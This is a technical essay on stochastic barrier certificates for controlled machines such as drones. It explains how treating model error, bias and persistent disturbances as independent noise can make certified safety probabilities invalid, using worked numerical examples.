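# Treating unmodeled dynamics and model residuals as random noise in closed-loop safety proofs

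## Safety proofs for controlled systems and the noise they assume

A probabilistic safety proof shows that a controlled machine will stay out of a set of dangerous states, with at least a stated probability, over a stated length of time. Researchers develop such proofs for drones, walking robots, cars and other machines whose motion nobody can predict exactly. Each proof relies on an imperfect model of the machine. A common practice is to treat the model's errors as a random disturbance, assign that disturbance a probability distribution, and use the distribution to compute the chance of an accident. The result is valid for the model, but whether it holds for the machine depends on whether the model's errors behave like random draws. Often they do not, because they can be biased in one direction, vary with the machine's position and speed, and persist from one moment to the next.

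### A drone near the ground

For a quadrotor drone that must hover without touching the floor, the *plant* is the drone itself, with its motors, its battery and the air around it. A *controller* reads the plant's measured state (height, velocity, tilt and so on) and responds with motor commands. Plant and controller together form the *closed loop*. The controller can be a small neural network. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that beat three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Its network has three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The *safe set* contains every state the drone may occupy, here all those with a height above zero. The remaining states make up the *unsafe set*.

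To prove anything about the closed loop one needs an equation that predicts the next state. This is the *nominal model*, written f. If x(k) is the state at step k and u(k) the control action, the model's prediction is f(x(k), u(k)), and the *residual* is the plant's actual next state minus that prediction:

r(k) = x(k+1) − f(x(k), u(k))

Close to the floor, the residual has a well-known physical source called the ground effect, in which air from the rotors builds up a cushion under the drone and pushes it upward. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) models the drone's motion as gravity plus nominal thrust plus an unknown force, and trains a neural network to predict that force from the state and the control inputs. The baseline controller landed with a height error of 0.13 m, and adding the learned force reduced the error to zero. If a network can predict the force from the state,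 the force is hardly random. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) also treats ground effect as a strong state-dependent disturbance. In its landing test, a standard feedback controller had a height-tracking error of 2.2 m, and an observer that estimated the force during flight cut this to about 0.15 m.

Other sources of error act far from the floor. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) notes that payloads or wind can change an aerial vehicle's dynamics enough to compromise a safety guarantee. On the fastest lap in Abu Dhabi, Bahnam and colleagues measured forces, moments and motor speeds well away from the nominal model, at times outside the 30% range over which they had varied its parameters in simulation. The most direct evidence on whether such errors are random comes from an earlier racing drone, Swift. *Champion-level drone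 racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports residuals recorded on the track, where the perception system's errors were stochastic but the dynamics model's were "largely deterministic".

Most probabilistic proofs nevertheless start from an equation of this form, with π for the controller:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))) + w(k)

A noise term w(k) replaces the residual. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026), which presents verification software, takes w(k) to be Gaussian with mean zero and a fixed spread, with each draw independent of the others. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of noise where f is a neural network that combines a learned model of the plant with a neural controller. The guarantee covers the network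 plus the noise, so it applies to the plant only if w(k) accounts for whatever the network failed to learn about it.

### The stochastic barrier certificate

A whole flight can go wrong in endlessly many ways, and following the probabilities forward through all of them is rarely feasible. A *stochastic barrier certificate* avoids this by means of a function B, which gives every state a number and satisfies three conditions:

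- B is nowhere negative.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From any safe state x, the expected value of B one step later is at most B(x) + c, for some fixed c ≥ 0.

If such a function exists, the probability that the closed loop reaches the unsafe set within N steps is at most B(x(0)) + cN, where x(0) is the starting state. This bound is the *certified probability* of a violation.

Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, give a short proof that treats every flight as frozen at the moment it leaves the safe set. B no longer changes in a frozen flight, and it grows by at most c per step on average in a flight still under way, so after N steps its expected value is at most B(x(0)) + cN. Any flight that left the safe set by step N is frozen at a state where B is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean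 m is at least 1 with probability at most m, so the probability of leaving the safe set within N steps is at most B(x(0)) + cN.

The idea goes back to work by the control theorist Harold Kushner in the 1960s. With c = 0, the successive values of B form a *supermartingale*, meaning that the average next value, given the whole history, is no greater than the present one. Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, compares this to a player's fortunes in an unfair game. For most machines no useful B with c = 0 exists, because noise keeps disturbing the plant even at its resting point. A positive c allows for that, but the bound then gets worse with every step. Some dependence on time is unavoidable when the noise is unbounded because, as Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues point out in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*,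 a large enough draw will eventually push the system out of any bounded set.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Let x be the drone's deviation, in metres, from a hovering height of 1 m, and let the safe heights lie between 0 and 2 m, so that the drone is safe while |x| < 1. Suppose the controller shrinks the deviation by 5% per step and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm:

x(k+1) = 0.95 x(k) + w(k)

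One suitable choice is B(x) = x², which is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the drone is unsafe. Its expected value after one step is 0.9025x² + 0.0001, which is at most x² + 0.0001, so c = 0.0001. A drone that starts 10 cm too low has B(x(0)) = 0.01. Over 100 steps, the certified upper bound on the probability of a violation is 0.01 + 100 × 0.0001, or 2%.

A steeper function gives a much tighter bound. With B(x) = x⁴, the expected value after one step is 0.8145x⁴ + 0.00054x² + 0.00000003, which exceeds x⁴ by at most about 0.0000004. The bound on the risk over the same 100 steps drops to about 0.014%, so the probability of staying safe is above 99.98%. Kushner notes the same effect in one of his examples, where the fastest-growing function gives the best bound on the path. The true risk in the model is even smaller, because the edge of the safe set is about 31 standard deviations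 from where the drone settles.

Slack of this kind is normal. Steinhardt and Tedrake verified a pendulum balanced upright for an hour, or 360,000 steps of a hundredth of a second, and certified failure probabilities below 1 in 1,000 for a fairly large region of starting states. Their estimate of the actual probability, from a linearised model, was as low as about 1 in 10 billion. The slack comes from the inequalities in the proof, and its size is unrelated to the size of the model error, so it cannot be relied on to cover that error.

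Better inequalities can tighten the bound. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) accounts for the controller's pull toward the centre. It requires the expected value of B at the next step to be at most B(x)/α + β, with α above 1. For the quadratic B above, this hardly matters at 100 steps. At 10,000 steps, the simple bound exceeds 100% and so is uninformative, while the paper's bound is about 64%. In practice, a computer searches for the B that minimises the bound subject to the conditions, usually among polynomials or functions that are constant on each cell of a grid.

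### Where the noise law enters

Two of the three conditions concern only the shape of B, so they can be checked without knowing the drone's dynamics. The third is an inequality containing an expected value, which depends on the noise distribution. Adding up the growth of B over N steps requires this inequality to hold at every state the closed loop can reach, given everything that has happened up to then. Overestimating the expected value only loosens the bound, but underestimating it invalidates the proof.

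In the drone example the requirement can be written out. Let m be the average of the next residual given the flight so far, and s² its variance around that average. The expected value of x² after the next step is then

(0.95x + m)² + s² = 0.9025x² + 1.9xm + m² + s²

The proof assumed m = 0 and s² = 0.0001. If m has the opposite sign to x and is not too large, the error pushes the drone back toward its hovering height, and B grows more slowly than the proof allows. If m has the same sign as x, the term 1.9xm adds to the growth at every step while the pattern lasts.

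Cosner and colleagues, whose controllers choose each action so that a barrier condition holds, assume that disturbances are independent and identically distributed. They note that, under this assumption, the expected next value given the whole history equals the expected next value given the current state alone. This equality does not hold when a gust lasts for twenty steps, because the past then helps predict the next disturbance. Two drones at the same height and speed, one in the gust and one in still air, have different expected next states, and a noise distribution fitted to the mixture of both is wrong for each of them.

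The guarantee can also fail when the errors average to zero over a data set. Suppose the nominal model is x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) and the controller applies u(k) = −0.05x(k), which gives the factor 0.95 used above, but the real drone follows x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k), with no randomness. The residual is then 0.1x(k). A pilot flies the drone to collect data, and its heights scatter evenly above and below the hovering height with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The recorded residuals therefore have mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm, the same as the noise in the proof. Under the controller, however, the real drone follows x(k+1) = 1.05x(k). If it starts 10 cm too low, it always hits the ground at step 48, although the certified probability of hitting the ground is 0.014%.

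The numbers are invented, and a real ground cushion would push the other way, lifting a drone that sinks. The proof's condition fails once the drone is more than about 3 cm from its hovering height, because one step turns x² into 1.1025x², which is then larger than x² + 0.0001. The errors at positive and negative x cancel when averaged over the whole data set, but the proof needs the average error at each x separately, including states that the closed loop can reach but the pilot never visited. When Mazouz and colleagues verify a neural network model, they divide the entire safe set into cells and bound the network's output on each one, because the condition has to hold everywhere in the set. Those bounds cover what the network will predict at a state, but not how far the plant will depart from that prediction.

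### Chance and ignorance

The simplest assumption about w(k) is that it is *independent noise*, drawn afresh at every step from the same distribution regardless of the state, the control action or the past. Small fluctuations in a sensor or a motor can come close to this. Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2023) write in *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design* that the vast majority of methods also assume the distribution is known, although in practice it generally is not. Their own method uses recorded samples of the noise instead and attaches a confidence level to the resulting bound. The samples must still be independent draws from a single distribution, so the method can handle an unknown noise distribution but not a residual that depends on the state.

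Noise can also be drawn at each step from a distribution that depends on the state. Santoyo and colleagues write it as σ(x)ξ, where ξ is a random draw and σ(x) scales it according to the plant's state x. Such noise arises naturally in a closed loop. Steinhardt and Tedrake analysed a cart balancing a pole with random errors in its sensors. The controller acted on the faulty readings, which fed the errors into the motion with a strength that varied with the pole's angle. Kushner expected noise to depend on the state in general. A barrier certificate can handle this dependence if the proof uses the correct distribution at each state.

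*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about something fixed but unknown. Suppose the engineer knows only that the drone's parcel weighs between 100 and 300 grams. Before take-off, the engineer can describe the weight by a probability distribution. But the weight does not change during the flight, so the residual it causes at a given state and thrust is the same at every step. After a few steps, the next residual can largely be predicted from past ones, so a model that draws a new weight at every step gets the conditional expectation wrong.

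*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) bases its proof on the distinction between epistemic uncertainty and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness drawn anew at every step. For every parameter value in a given set, the controller must meet its specification with at least a required probability over the noise. The parcel's weight would go into the set and the jitter of the motors into the probability. The more common practice is to put both into w(k) and compute a single probability. When the "noise" is really model error, a certified probability of 0.014% could be the share of flights that end on the floor, a degree of confidence in the nominal model, or neither.

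## How model error is turned into a noise term

An engineer who replaces the residual with a noise term w(k) needs a probability distribution for it, and usually fits one to recorded residuals. These residuals include very different kinds of error, and a single variance captures only their overall size.

### Four parts of a residual

A residual can have up to four parts:

- A *constant bias*, b. Propellers that give slightly more thrust than the nominal model predicts push the drone up by the same amount at every step.
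- A *function of the current state and input*, g(x, u). The ground effect is an example, since it depends on height and thrust.
- An *effect of hidden past motion*, h. A parcel on a cable pulls the drone toward whichever side it is swinging, and a model with no state for the parcel cannot predict the pull.
- *True noise*, v, which nobody could predict even from a complete record of the past.

r(k) = b + g(x(k), u(k)) + h(k) + v(k)

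Averages define the terms of the split exactly. The average of all recorded residuals is b. The average of the residuals at one particular state and input is b + g. The average of those that also share the same past, including the motion of everything the model omits, is b + g + h. The difference between an individual residual and this last average is v.

According to the *law of total variance*, the variance of a quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Grouping the residuals first by state and input, and then by their past as well, gives

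Var(r) = Var(g) + Var(h) + Var(v)

The bias b does not appear in the variance of the residuals because a constant has no variance. If the engineer assumes a mean of zero and estimates the noise variance as the average squared residual, the estimate includes the bias and equals b² + Var(g) + Var(h) + Var(v).

Suppose that b is 5 mm and that g, h and v each have a standard deviation of 5 mm. Each part contributes 25 mm², so the total is 100 mm² and its square root is 1 cm, the same noise level as in the hovering example above. A drone whose residual is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm has the same pooled figure, and so does a drone that ends every step exactly 1 cm lower than predicted. If no controller corrects the errors, the constant error displaces the drone by 1 metre over 100 steps, while pure noise typically displaces it by 10 cm because errors in opposite directions partly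 cancel.

The pooled figure also depends on where the pilot records the data. If most of the data come from a height of two metres, few residuals contain any ground effect, so Var(g) is small even if the effect is strong at ten centimetres.

In the barrier condition, the average next residual m is b + g + h, and the variance s² around it is the variance of v. Pooling sets m to zero and adds its average square to s². This discards the direction of the average residual, even though the larger noise term looks cautious. The expected growth of B then omits the term 1.9xm, which accounts for the residual's average effect and how it can push the drone toward the edge at every step.

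### Errors that the input causes

A simpler division comes from *system identification*, the fitting of models to recorded inputs and outputs. In his 1997 plenary talk *Identification, Model Validation and Control*, the control theorist Lennart Ljung lists two questions to ask about a fitted model's residuals: are they unpredictable, and do they contain clear traces of the input? The second question separates errors that the input causes from errors that would be the same whatever the input. If an experiment were repeated in the same weather with different motor commands, the force of a gust would be the same, but the error from a wrong thrust coefficient would change.

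Two errors in the same one of the four parts above can fall on different sides of this division. For example, a swinging parcel and a long gust are both hidden motion, but the drone's commands can set the parcel swinging and don't affect the gust.

Model error that is proportional to the input is easy to confuse with a disturbance. If the input stays within limits during the experiment, so does the error, and an analyst can treat it as a bounded disturbance without contradicting the data. But a new controller changes the input, which also changes the error.

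Treating model error as a bounded disturbance can hide instability, because a wrong estimate of the response to the input can destabilise a stable linear loop, while a bounded external disturbance cannot. In a hypothetical example, the nominal model is x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), but the plant responds 10% more strongly, so x(k+1) = x(k) + 1.1u(k). In tests with inputs between −1 and 1, the error never exceeds 0.1. The engineer records it as a disturbance of at most 0.1 and chooses the controller u(k) = −1.9x(k). Under these assumptions, the size of the next deviation is at most 0.9|x| + 0.1, so a machine that starts within 1 unit of its target stays within 1 unit forever. The real closed loop follows x(k+1) = −1.09x(k), so the deviation alternates in sign and grows 9% per step. From a start at 0.5, its size passes 1 at the ninth step.

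The data may not reveal a model error that matters in closed loop. In the same talk, Ljung took a system with two lags, a slow one with a time constant of 1 second and a fast one with a time constant of 0.05 seconds. A first-order model, which can represent only one lag, fitted the data well and passed the validation tests. Ljung then used the model to design a high-gain controller with a target bandwidth of 10 Hz, and the closed loop was unstable. At 10 Hz the fast lag alone reduces the response to less than a third of its amplitude and delays it by a fifth of a cycle. The experiment had barely excited the system in that range, and Ljung lists behavior outside the excited frequencies among the things an identification experiment cannot reveal.

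System identification software includes routine checks for both of Ljung's questions. MathWorks' *What Is Residual Analysis*, the documentation for one such package, describes a *whiteness test*, which looks for correlation between residuals at different times, and an *independence test*, which looks for correlation between residuals and inputs. In a closed loop, the controller reacts to each residual, so later inputs depend on it. For closed-loop data, MathWorks therefore advises concentrating on the correlation of residuals with earlier inputs.

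Correlation detects only linear relationships. If the input varies symmetrically around zero and the residual is proportional to its square, the correlation between them is zero, although the input determines the residual completely. Such an error can pass as noise in both tests.

Ljung proposed fitting a second model, a *model error model*, from the input to the residual, and plotting it with its uncertainty at each frequency. The nominal model passes if the uncertainty region includes zero error. In an example with simulated data and weak white noise, the first model to pass was of ninth order. Ljung thought engineers could still design with a simpler model if they kept the error model with it and used it to decide how robust the controller must be. A single noise variance cannot show how the model error varies with frequency.

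### Fitting errors as process noise

The simplest method starts with a fitted model and a set of recorded transitions. The engineer computes the residual of each transition and averages the squared residuals. For a plant with several states, the engineer also averages the products of residuals from different states, which gives a covariance matrix R. In the proof, the engineer then uses w(k), with mean zero and covariance R, as the *process noise*, meaning noise in the plant's motion rather than in its sensors.

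All four parts of the residual contribute to R, but only v has the properties that the proof uses. Moving the mean residual into the nominal model removes the bias, at least under the conditions of the recording. The dependence on state and input and the persistence of hidden motion are still lumped into R.

Fitting software also reports the covariance of the estimated parameters, which is even less suitable. Douma, Bombois and Van den Hof point out in *Validity of the Standard Cross-Correlation Test for Model Structure Validation* that the usual formula for this covariance assumes that the true system belongs to the class of models being considered. An uncertainty region based on this formula is sure to be meaningful only when the model's errors are due to noise in the data.

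Outside that case, more data can make matters worse. Ljung (2001) observes in *Estimating Linear Time-Invariant Models of Nonlinear Time-Varying Systems* that such regions mostly shrink to zero as the data grow, even when the system is nonlinear and the model is linear. The parameter covariance measures how much the fit would vary if the experiment were repeated. With a hundred times more data, the estimates vary about a tenth as much, but a straight line fitted to a curve stays just as far from the curve. An engineer who took the noise level from this covariance would therefore assume almost no noise in the proof, even though the structural error had not shrunk.

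### The variance of a Gaussian process

Engineers use a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions, to learn the residual as a function of the state. They choose a *kernel*, a formula for how similar the residuals at two states should be, and supply recorded residuals. The Gaussian process then gives a mean and a variance for the residual at every state. The mean corrects the nominal model, and in this recipe the variance becomes the variance of w(k) at that state.

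Where data are dense, the mean absorbs most of the bias and of the function g(x, u), which improves on a single covariance for the whole state space. The variance measures how little the data constrain a fixed but unknown function, but the recipe wrongly treats this uncertainty as new random noise at each step. The recipe also omits the correlation between errors at neighbouring states, which matters because a drone passes through such states one after another.

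Menner and Berntorp (2023), in *Gaussian Processes with State-Dependent Noise for Stochastic Control*, stress that the variance of a plain Gaussian process depends on where the data lie and not on the measured values. It therefore does not measure how large the errors are. If the variance before any data is 1 and the assumed measurement noise has variance 0.01, one recorded residual reduces the variance at that state to about 0.01, whether the residual was a millimetre or a metre. The measured values affect the variance only if the engineer also uses them to tune the kernel or the assumed noise. In Menner and Berntorp's illustration, measurements scatter little in one region and a lot in another, but the standard method gives the same uncertainty in both.

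Their remedy uses two Gaussian processes, one to estimate the unknown function and one to map the noise variance from the squared differences between the measurements and that estimate. Since each estimate depends on the other, the algorithm alternates between them until they converge. The map is more informative than a single matrix R, but it has the same problem at a smaller scale. If the estimated function is too smooth to follow the true one, or if hidden motion shifts the measurements, the squared differences include the resulting error, which then appears in the map as noise. Menner and Berntorp acknowledge that their noise term covers "noise or uncertainty arising from imperfect sensors, perception, model uncertainty, or the like". The controller then has to satisfy *chance constraints*, which require the state to lie in the permitted set with at least a specified probability.

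*Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Aoki, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates model uncertainty from noise more clearly. It simulates an off-road vehicle whose residual is a deterministic function of slope, terrain, turning and speed. The recorded residuals contained no noise, and the only noise variance was a setting in the Gaussian process. The controller used the mean to predict the motion and the variance to find routes on which early measurements would reduce later uncertainty. Compared with learning only from whatever data came along, this raised the rate of reaching the goal by 19.3 percentage points with frequent model updates and by 27.4 with infrequent ones. Driving over well-chosen ground reduced the uncertainty, but it could not have reduced real randomness in the motion. The study tests performance and offers no safety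 proof, but using the same variance in a proof as w(k) would describe randomness that the simulated vehicle did not have.

### A neural network plus Gaussian noise

In this approach, a neural network replaces the nominal equation, as in the 2022 verification method of Mazouz and colleagues. Their algorithm takes the network, the noise covariance R, the safe set and the required probability as inputs. It returns a barrier certificate and, if the certified probability is too low, a correction to the controller. The theorem has no separate term for the difference between the network and the plant, so R has to account for any such difference.

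Variations in the certified probability confirm that it describes the network rather than the pendulum. For the same pendulum, with the safe set divided into 480 cells, the method certified a 99.5% probability of safety when the network had one hidden layer and 12.4% when it had five. Dividing the safe set into 1,920 cells raised the 12.4% to 49.2%, because the computer could then compute tighter bounds on the network's output.

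These are lower bounds, so a loose one is only unhelpful. The danger is a network that is easy to enclose but predicts the plant badly, because the certificate can then be tight and wrong. Checking the network against the plant is a separate task, and choosing R raises the earlier questions about fitting errors again. A large network may also fit its training data more closely than other data, so its training errors can understate even the average error elsewhere.

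The network can learn the bias and the function of state and input wherever it has enough data, but it cannot learn the effect of hidden motion from the current state alone. The proof either treats what the network fails to learn as noise of the same size everywhere or omits it. Mazouz and colleagues used simulated machines, such as a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a wheeled robot. They showed that certificates for networks can be computed, but did not test whether real machines satisfy them.

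### A generative model of the residual

A *generative model* produces random samples that resemble its training data. Here, the training data are recorded pairs of states and residuals. Given a new state and a random seed, the model returns a possible residual. Sampling with many seeds gives a distribution of residuals for that state, which the proof or the controller uses to compute the expected value of the barrier function at the next step. Pan and colleagues mention SHIELD, which learns such a stochastic residual from the recorded motion of a humanoid robot.

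This method preserves more information about the model error than the others. The distribution can have a nonzero mean, which represents bias, and that mean can change with the state. The distribution can also be non-Gaussian. For example, if a foot usually grips but occasionally slips, the residuals form two clusters, which a generative model can reproduce but a single covariance can't.

Hidden motion is still a problem when the model receives only the current state. If a parcel swings left half the time and right half the time, a well-trained model will sample left and right pulls equally often. Each sample looks realistic on its own, but the simulated pull switches sides at random from step to step, while the real parcel pulls the same way for many steps in a row. Giving the model the recent past as well can help, if that is enough to show where the parcel is.

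*LUCID* (2025) presents a related verification tool that uses *conditional mean embeddings* instead of the random samples. These estimate the expected value of the barrier function after one step as a weighted average over recorded transitions, giving most weight to those that began near the state in question. For two nonlinear benchmarks, the tool computed a barrier from 1,000 samples for a horizon of five steps. According to the paper, these results certify safety only for the distribution constructed from the observed data. The experimenters added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the benchmarks, so the tests show how the method handles a limited sample of real randomness, but not how it handles an error that repeats.

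### Why engineers use noise

Treating the residual as noise makes the proof computable. If y is the predicted next state and w is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expected value of (y + w)⁴ is y⁴ + 6σ²y² + 3σ⁴, which is also a polynomial in y. Any polynomial barrier, the kind Mazouz and colleagues use in their proof, also has an expected value that is a polynomial in y, because the averages of the powers of w are constants. A standard convex optimisation program can then search for the barrier.

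Independence also reduces computation, because the proof doesn't have to include the past. Without it, the barrier function needs extra variables for the hidden motion. On a grid with ten cells per dimension, each extra variable multiplies the number of cells by ten. Mazouz and colleagues already faced long computing times without any hidden states. For a cart with a pole, using four times as many cells raised the certified probability from 37.5% to 59.9%, but increased the computing time from 18 minutes to nearly four hours.

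The main alternative is to assume the worst error at every step. In the hovering example, the controller shrinks the deviation by 5% per step, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. An engineer who instead allows any error up to 3 cm has to plan for a 3 cm error in the same direction at every step, which would push the drone 60 cm from its hovering height. With independent noise, the deviation settles at a standard deviation of 3.2 cm. It stays this small because random errors partly cancel between steps, a benefit that is lost if the error is persistent. Pan and colleagues move away from controllers that use a known worst-case bound because they find them overly conservative.

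An engineer can also use a noise term without explaining the error. Aoki and colleagues name tyre-terrain interaction, aerodynamic disturbances and the forces of flowing water as effects that are difficult to model in advance. Some adaptive methods avoid both noise and worst-case bounds by assuming that the residual is a combination of known functions with unknown coefficients. Pan and colleagues object that someone has to supply those functions, and that the guarantee fails if they do not describe the real error well enough. A noise term does not require such functions, and the engineer does not need to know whether the error comes from the air, the battery or the parcel to write one down, although the source determines whether the errors will cancel.

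### How recent papers word the assumption

Papers from 2025 and 2026 rarely state that model error is random; more often, their equations imply it. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) gives the example of a drone in turbulent air. Thrust and steering enter the equation as the control input, and turbulence enters as Brownian motion, a continuous-time form of independent noise, with a strength that depends on the drone's state. The paper says that prior knowledge may approximate the deterministic part of such a system, but that disturbances from wind or sensors are unknown. The method does not need an exact model, because it estimates the distribution of the state from repeated runs. But the equation can represent wind only as a fixed function of state and control or as noise that is independent from one moment to the next, and a gust lasting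 two seconds is neither.

Their safety requirement, a probability of at least 1 − ε, also differs from the certified probability in a barrier proof because it applies to each moment separately. If a drone has a 1% chance of being outside the safe region at any given moment, and a flight contains 500 independent moments, the chance of at least one violation is above 99%. "99% safety" can therefore mean very different things in two papers, even if the noise model in each is accurate.

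*Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses a broader word, addressing systems "subject to uncertainty" and providing "certified lower bounds" on the probability of remaining safe. In ordinary English, uncertainty includes not knowing a fixed quantity, such as a parcel's weight, but in a stochastic barrier proof it has to mean a random variable with a distribution. The title of *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) describes the distribution as unknown. This is a weaker assumption than a known Gaussian, but it still requires the disturbance to have a distribution.

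Pan and colleagues describe the plant in terms closer to the physics, as a nominal model plus an unknown residual d(x) that depends on the state and may change over time. A neural network estimates d(x) during flight, and *conformal prediction*, a statistical method, uses the network's recent errors to compute an interval that should contain the true residual with probability at least 1 − α. The controller then guards against every residual in the interval. The residual itself need not be random, because the probability refers to the chance that the interval misses it.

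In a remark, Pan and colleagues consider separate intervals for each dimension of the residual and multiply their confidence levels, assuming that the intervals hold independently. Three intervals at 95% would give a joint confidence of 85.7%. This assumption may fail because a single gust can disturb all three dimensions at once. Without it, the highest joint confidence that the separate levels can guarantee is 85%. The difference is small in this case, and their controller avoids the issue by using one bound for the largest error in any dimension.

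*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) notes that when both the barrier and the controller come from data, the condition on expected growth may fail across the state space even though it appears sound on the training data. The proposed monitor checks the condition against the plant's actual motion during operation and keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. Because the monitor needs evidence from the plant, it can detect a drone's faulty certificate only once the drone is flying.

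## What a constant bias does to a certified probability

A proof that models a constant error as noise assumes that errors partly cancel between steps, but constant errors never do. A short calculation gives the size of this mistake for a one-dimensional loop.

### Two errors of the same size

An example closed loop, x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + e(k), starts at x = 0 and is safe while |x| is at most 0.8. The recorded errors e have a root mean square of 0.05.

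Suppose first that e is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. Each step multiplies the variance of x by 0.95², or 0.9025, and adds 0.0025. The variance settles at 0.0025/0.0975, or about 0.0256, so x has a long-run standard deviation of about 0.16. The limit of 0.8 is five standard deviations from the centre. The chance that x is outside the limit at any one step is at most about 6 in 10 million, so the chance of any violation in 100 steps is below about 6 in 100,000.

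Suppose e is 0.05 at every step. After k steps x equals 1 − 0.95^k, which rises toward 1.0, where the controller's 5% pull offsets e. Since x is 0.796 at step 31 and 0.806 at step 32, every run first violates the limit at step 32.

An engineer who assumes a mean of zero and averages the squared errors gets 0.0025 in both cases, and so certifies the same probability. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) makes this zero-mean assumption.

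A residual can also be part bias and part noise. In the table, the root mean square stays at 0.05 and only the mix changes. The last column gives the chance that x is outside the limit at a single step, once the loop has settled.

| Bias per step | Share of the mean square | x settles around | Standard deviation of x | Chance of being outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.00006% |
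| 0.01 | 4% | 0.2 | 0.157 | 0.007% |
| 0.02 | 16% | 0.4 | 0.147 | 0.3% |
| 0.03 | 36% | 0.6 | 0.128 | 6% |
| 0.04 | 64% | 0.8 | 0.096 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |

A bias that makes up only 4% of the mean square multiplies the risk by about 110. Smaller certified probabilities are more sensitive to bias, because a small shift in a Gaussian's centre changes the probability by the largest factor far out in the tail.

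### The bias-to-noise ratio

The same calculation works for any loop x(k+1) = ax(k) + e(k) with a between 0 and 1. An error made j steps ago still contributes a^j times its original size. Constant errors of size b all have the same sign, so their contributions add up directly:

b(1 + a + a² + …) = b/(1 − a)

For independent errors with standard deviation s, the variances add up instead:

s²(1 + a² + a⁴ + …) = s²/(1 − a²)

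The long-run standard deviation is therefore s/√(1 − a²). Setting b equal to s and dividing the first result by this one gives the *bias-to-noise ratio*:

√((1 + a)/(1 − a))

For a = 0.95, the loop amplifies bias 20 times and noise 3.2 times, so a unit of bias has about 6.2 times the effect of a unit of noise. The ratio is 1.7 for a = 0.5, 14 for a = 0.99 and 45 for a = 0.999. It is highest in slow, gently controlled loops because they still carry the effects of many past errors, which partly cancel if they are independent but not if they come from a constant bias.

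The ratio grows with the number of steps. It is 1 after one step, since a single error moves the plant equally far whatever its origin. For the 0.95 loop, it is 3.1 after ten steps and 5.1 after 32. A proof over a handful of steps can thus remain valid despite a bias that would invalidate a proof over a thousand.

*Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) derives the noise term in this ratio for nonlinear systems. If one step of the noise-free system multiplies the distance between two states by at most a, the paper's bound on the gap between a noisy run and its noise-free counterpart after t steps is proportional to √((1 − a^(2t))/(1 − a²)). In the 0.95 loop with noise of 0.05, this formula puts at least 99.9% of runs within about 0.67 of the noise-free path at any one step, whereas the constant error moves x to 1.0. This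 does not contradict the theorem, which requires zero-mean noise and accounts for steady disturbances in a separate, deterministic term.

Shortening the time step can greatly improve the certified probability without any change to the machine. Suppose the engineer models the same motion in steps a tenth as long. The factor per step becomes 0.9949, and the constant push adds about 0.0051 per step. The plant still heads for 1.0 and passes 0.8 at the same moment. But if the engineer treats 0.0051 as the standard deviation of independent noise, the predicted spread of x falls from 0.16 to 0.05, which puts the limit 16 standard deviations away. This happens because shorter steps divide the same steady push into more pieces, all of which the engineer treats as independent.

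A stronger controller reduces both the bias-to-noise ratio and the drift itself. With a = 0.5, the constant error of 0.05 moves x only to 0.1. However, the higher gain can destabilise a plant with fast unmodeled dynamics, as in Ljung's two-lag example. Engineers also use *integral action*, in which the controller adds up past deviations and applies a correction based on the sum. In a stable linear loop, this eventually removes the offset from a constant bias. But the sum becomes another state that the barrier has to cover, and x can still pass the limit before the sum has built up.

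### The loss inside a barrier proof

A barrier certificate for the 0.95 loop can use the function B(x) = (x/0.8)⁴, which equals 1 at the limit. Under Gaussian noise of 0.05, the expected value of B grows by at most c = 0.00065 per step. Since B starts at zero, the certificate bounds the probability of a violation within 100 steps at 6.5%. With the constant error, one step from x = 0.5 raises B from 0.153 to 0.185. This increase is about 50 times larger than c, so the proof no longer holds.

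The zero-mean assumption leaves out this growth, as it did the term 1.9xm for the hovering drone. Santoyo and colleagues also use zero-mean normal noise, whose odd powers average to zero. If the noise has mean m and the predicted next state is y, the expected fourth power of the actual next state also contains the term 4y³m, which is positive whenever the bias pushes the plant outward.

A general bound on the damage needs only two numbers. Let the plant's true average next state differ from the model's by at most δ, with the noise around that average as assumed, and let L be the steepest slope of B. A shift of δ changes B by at most Lδ, so the expected value of B after one step is at most B(x) + c + Lδ. Over N steps the bound on the probability of a violation becomes

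B(x(0)) + cN + NLδ

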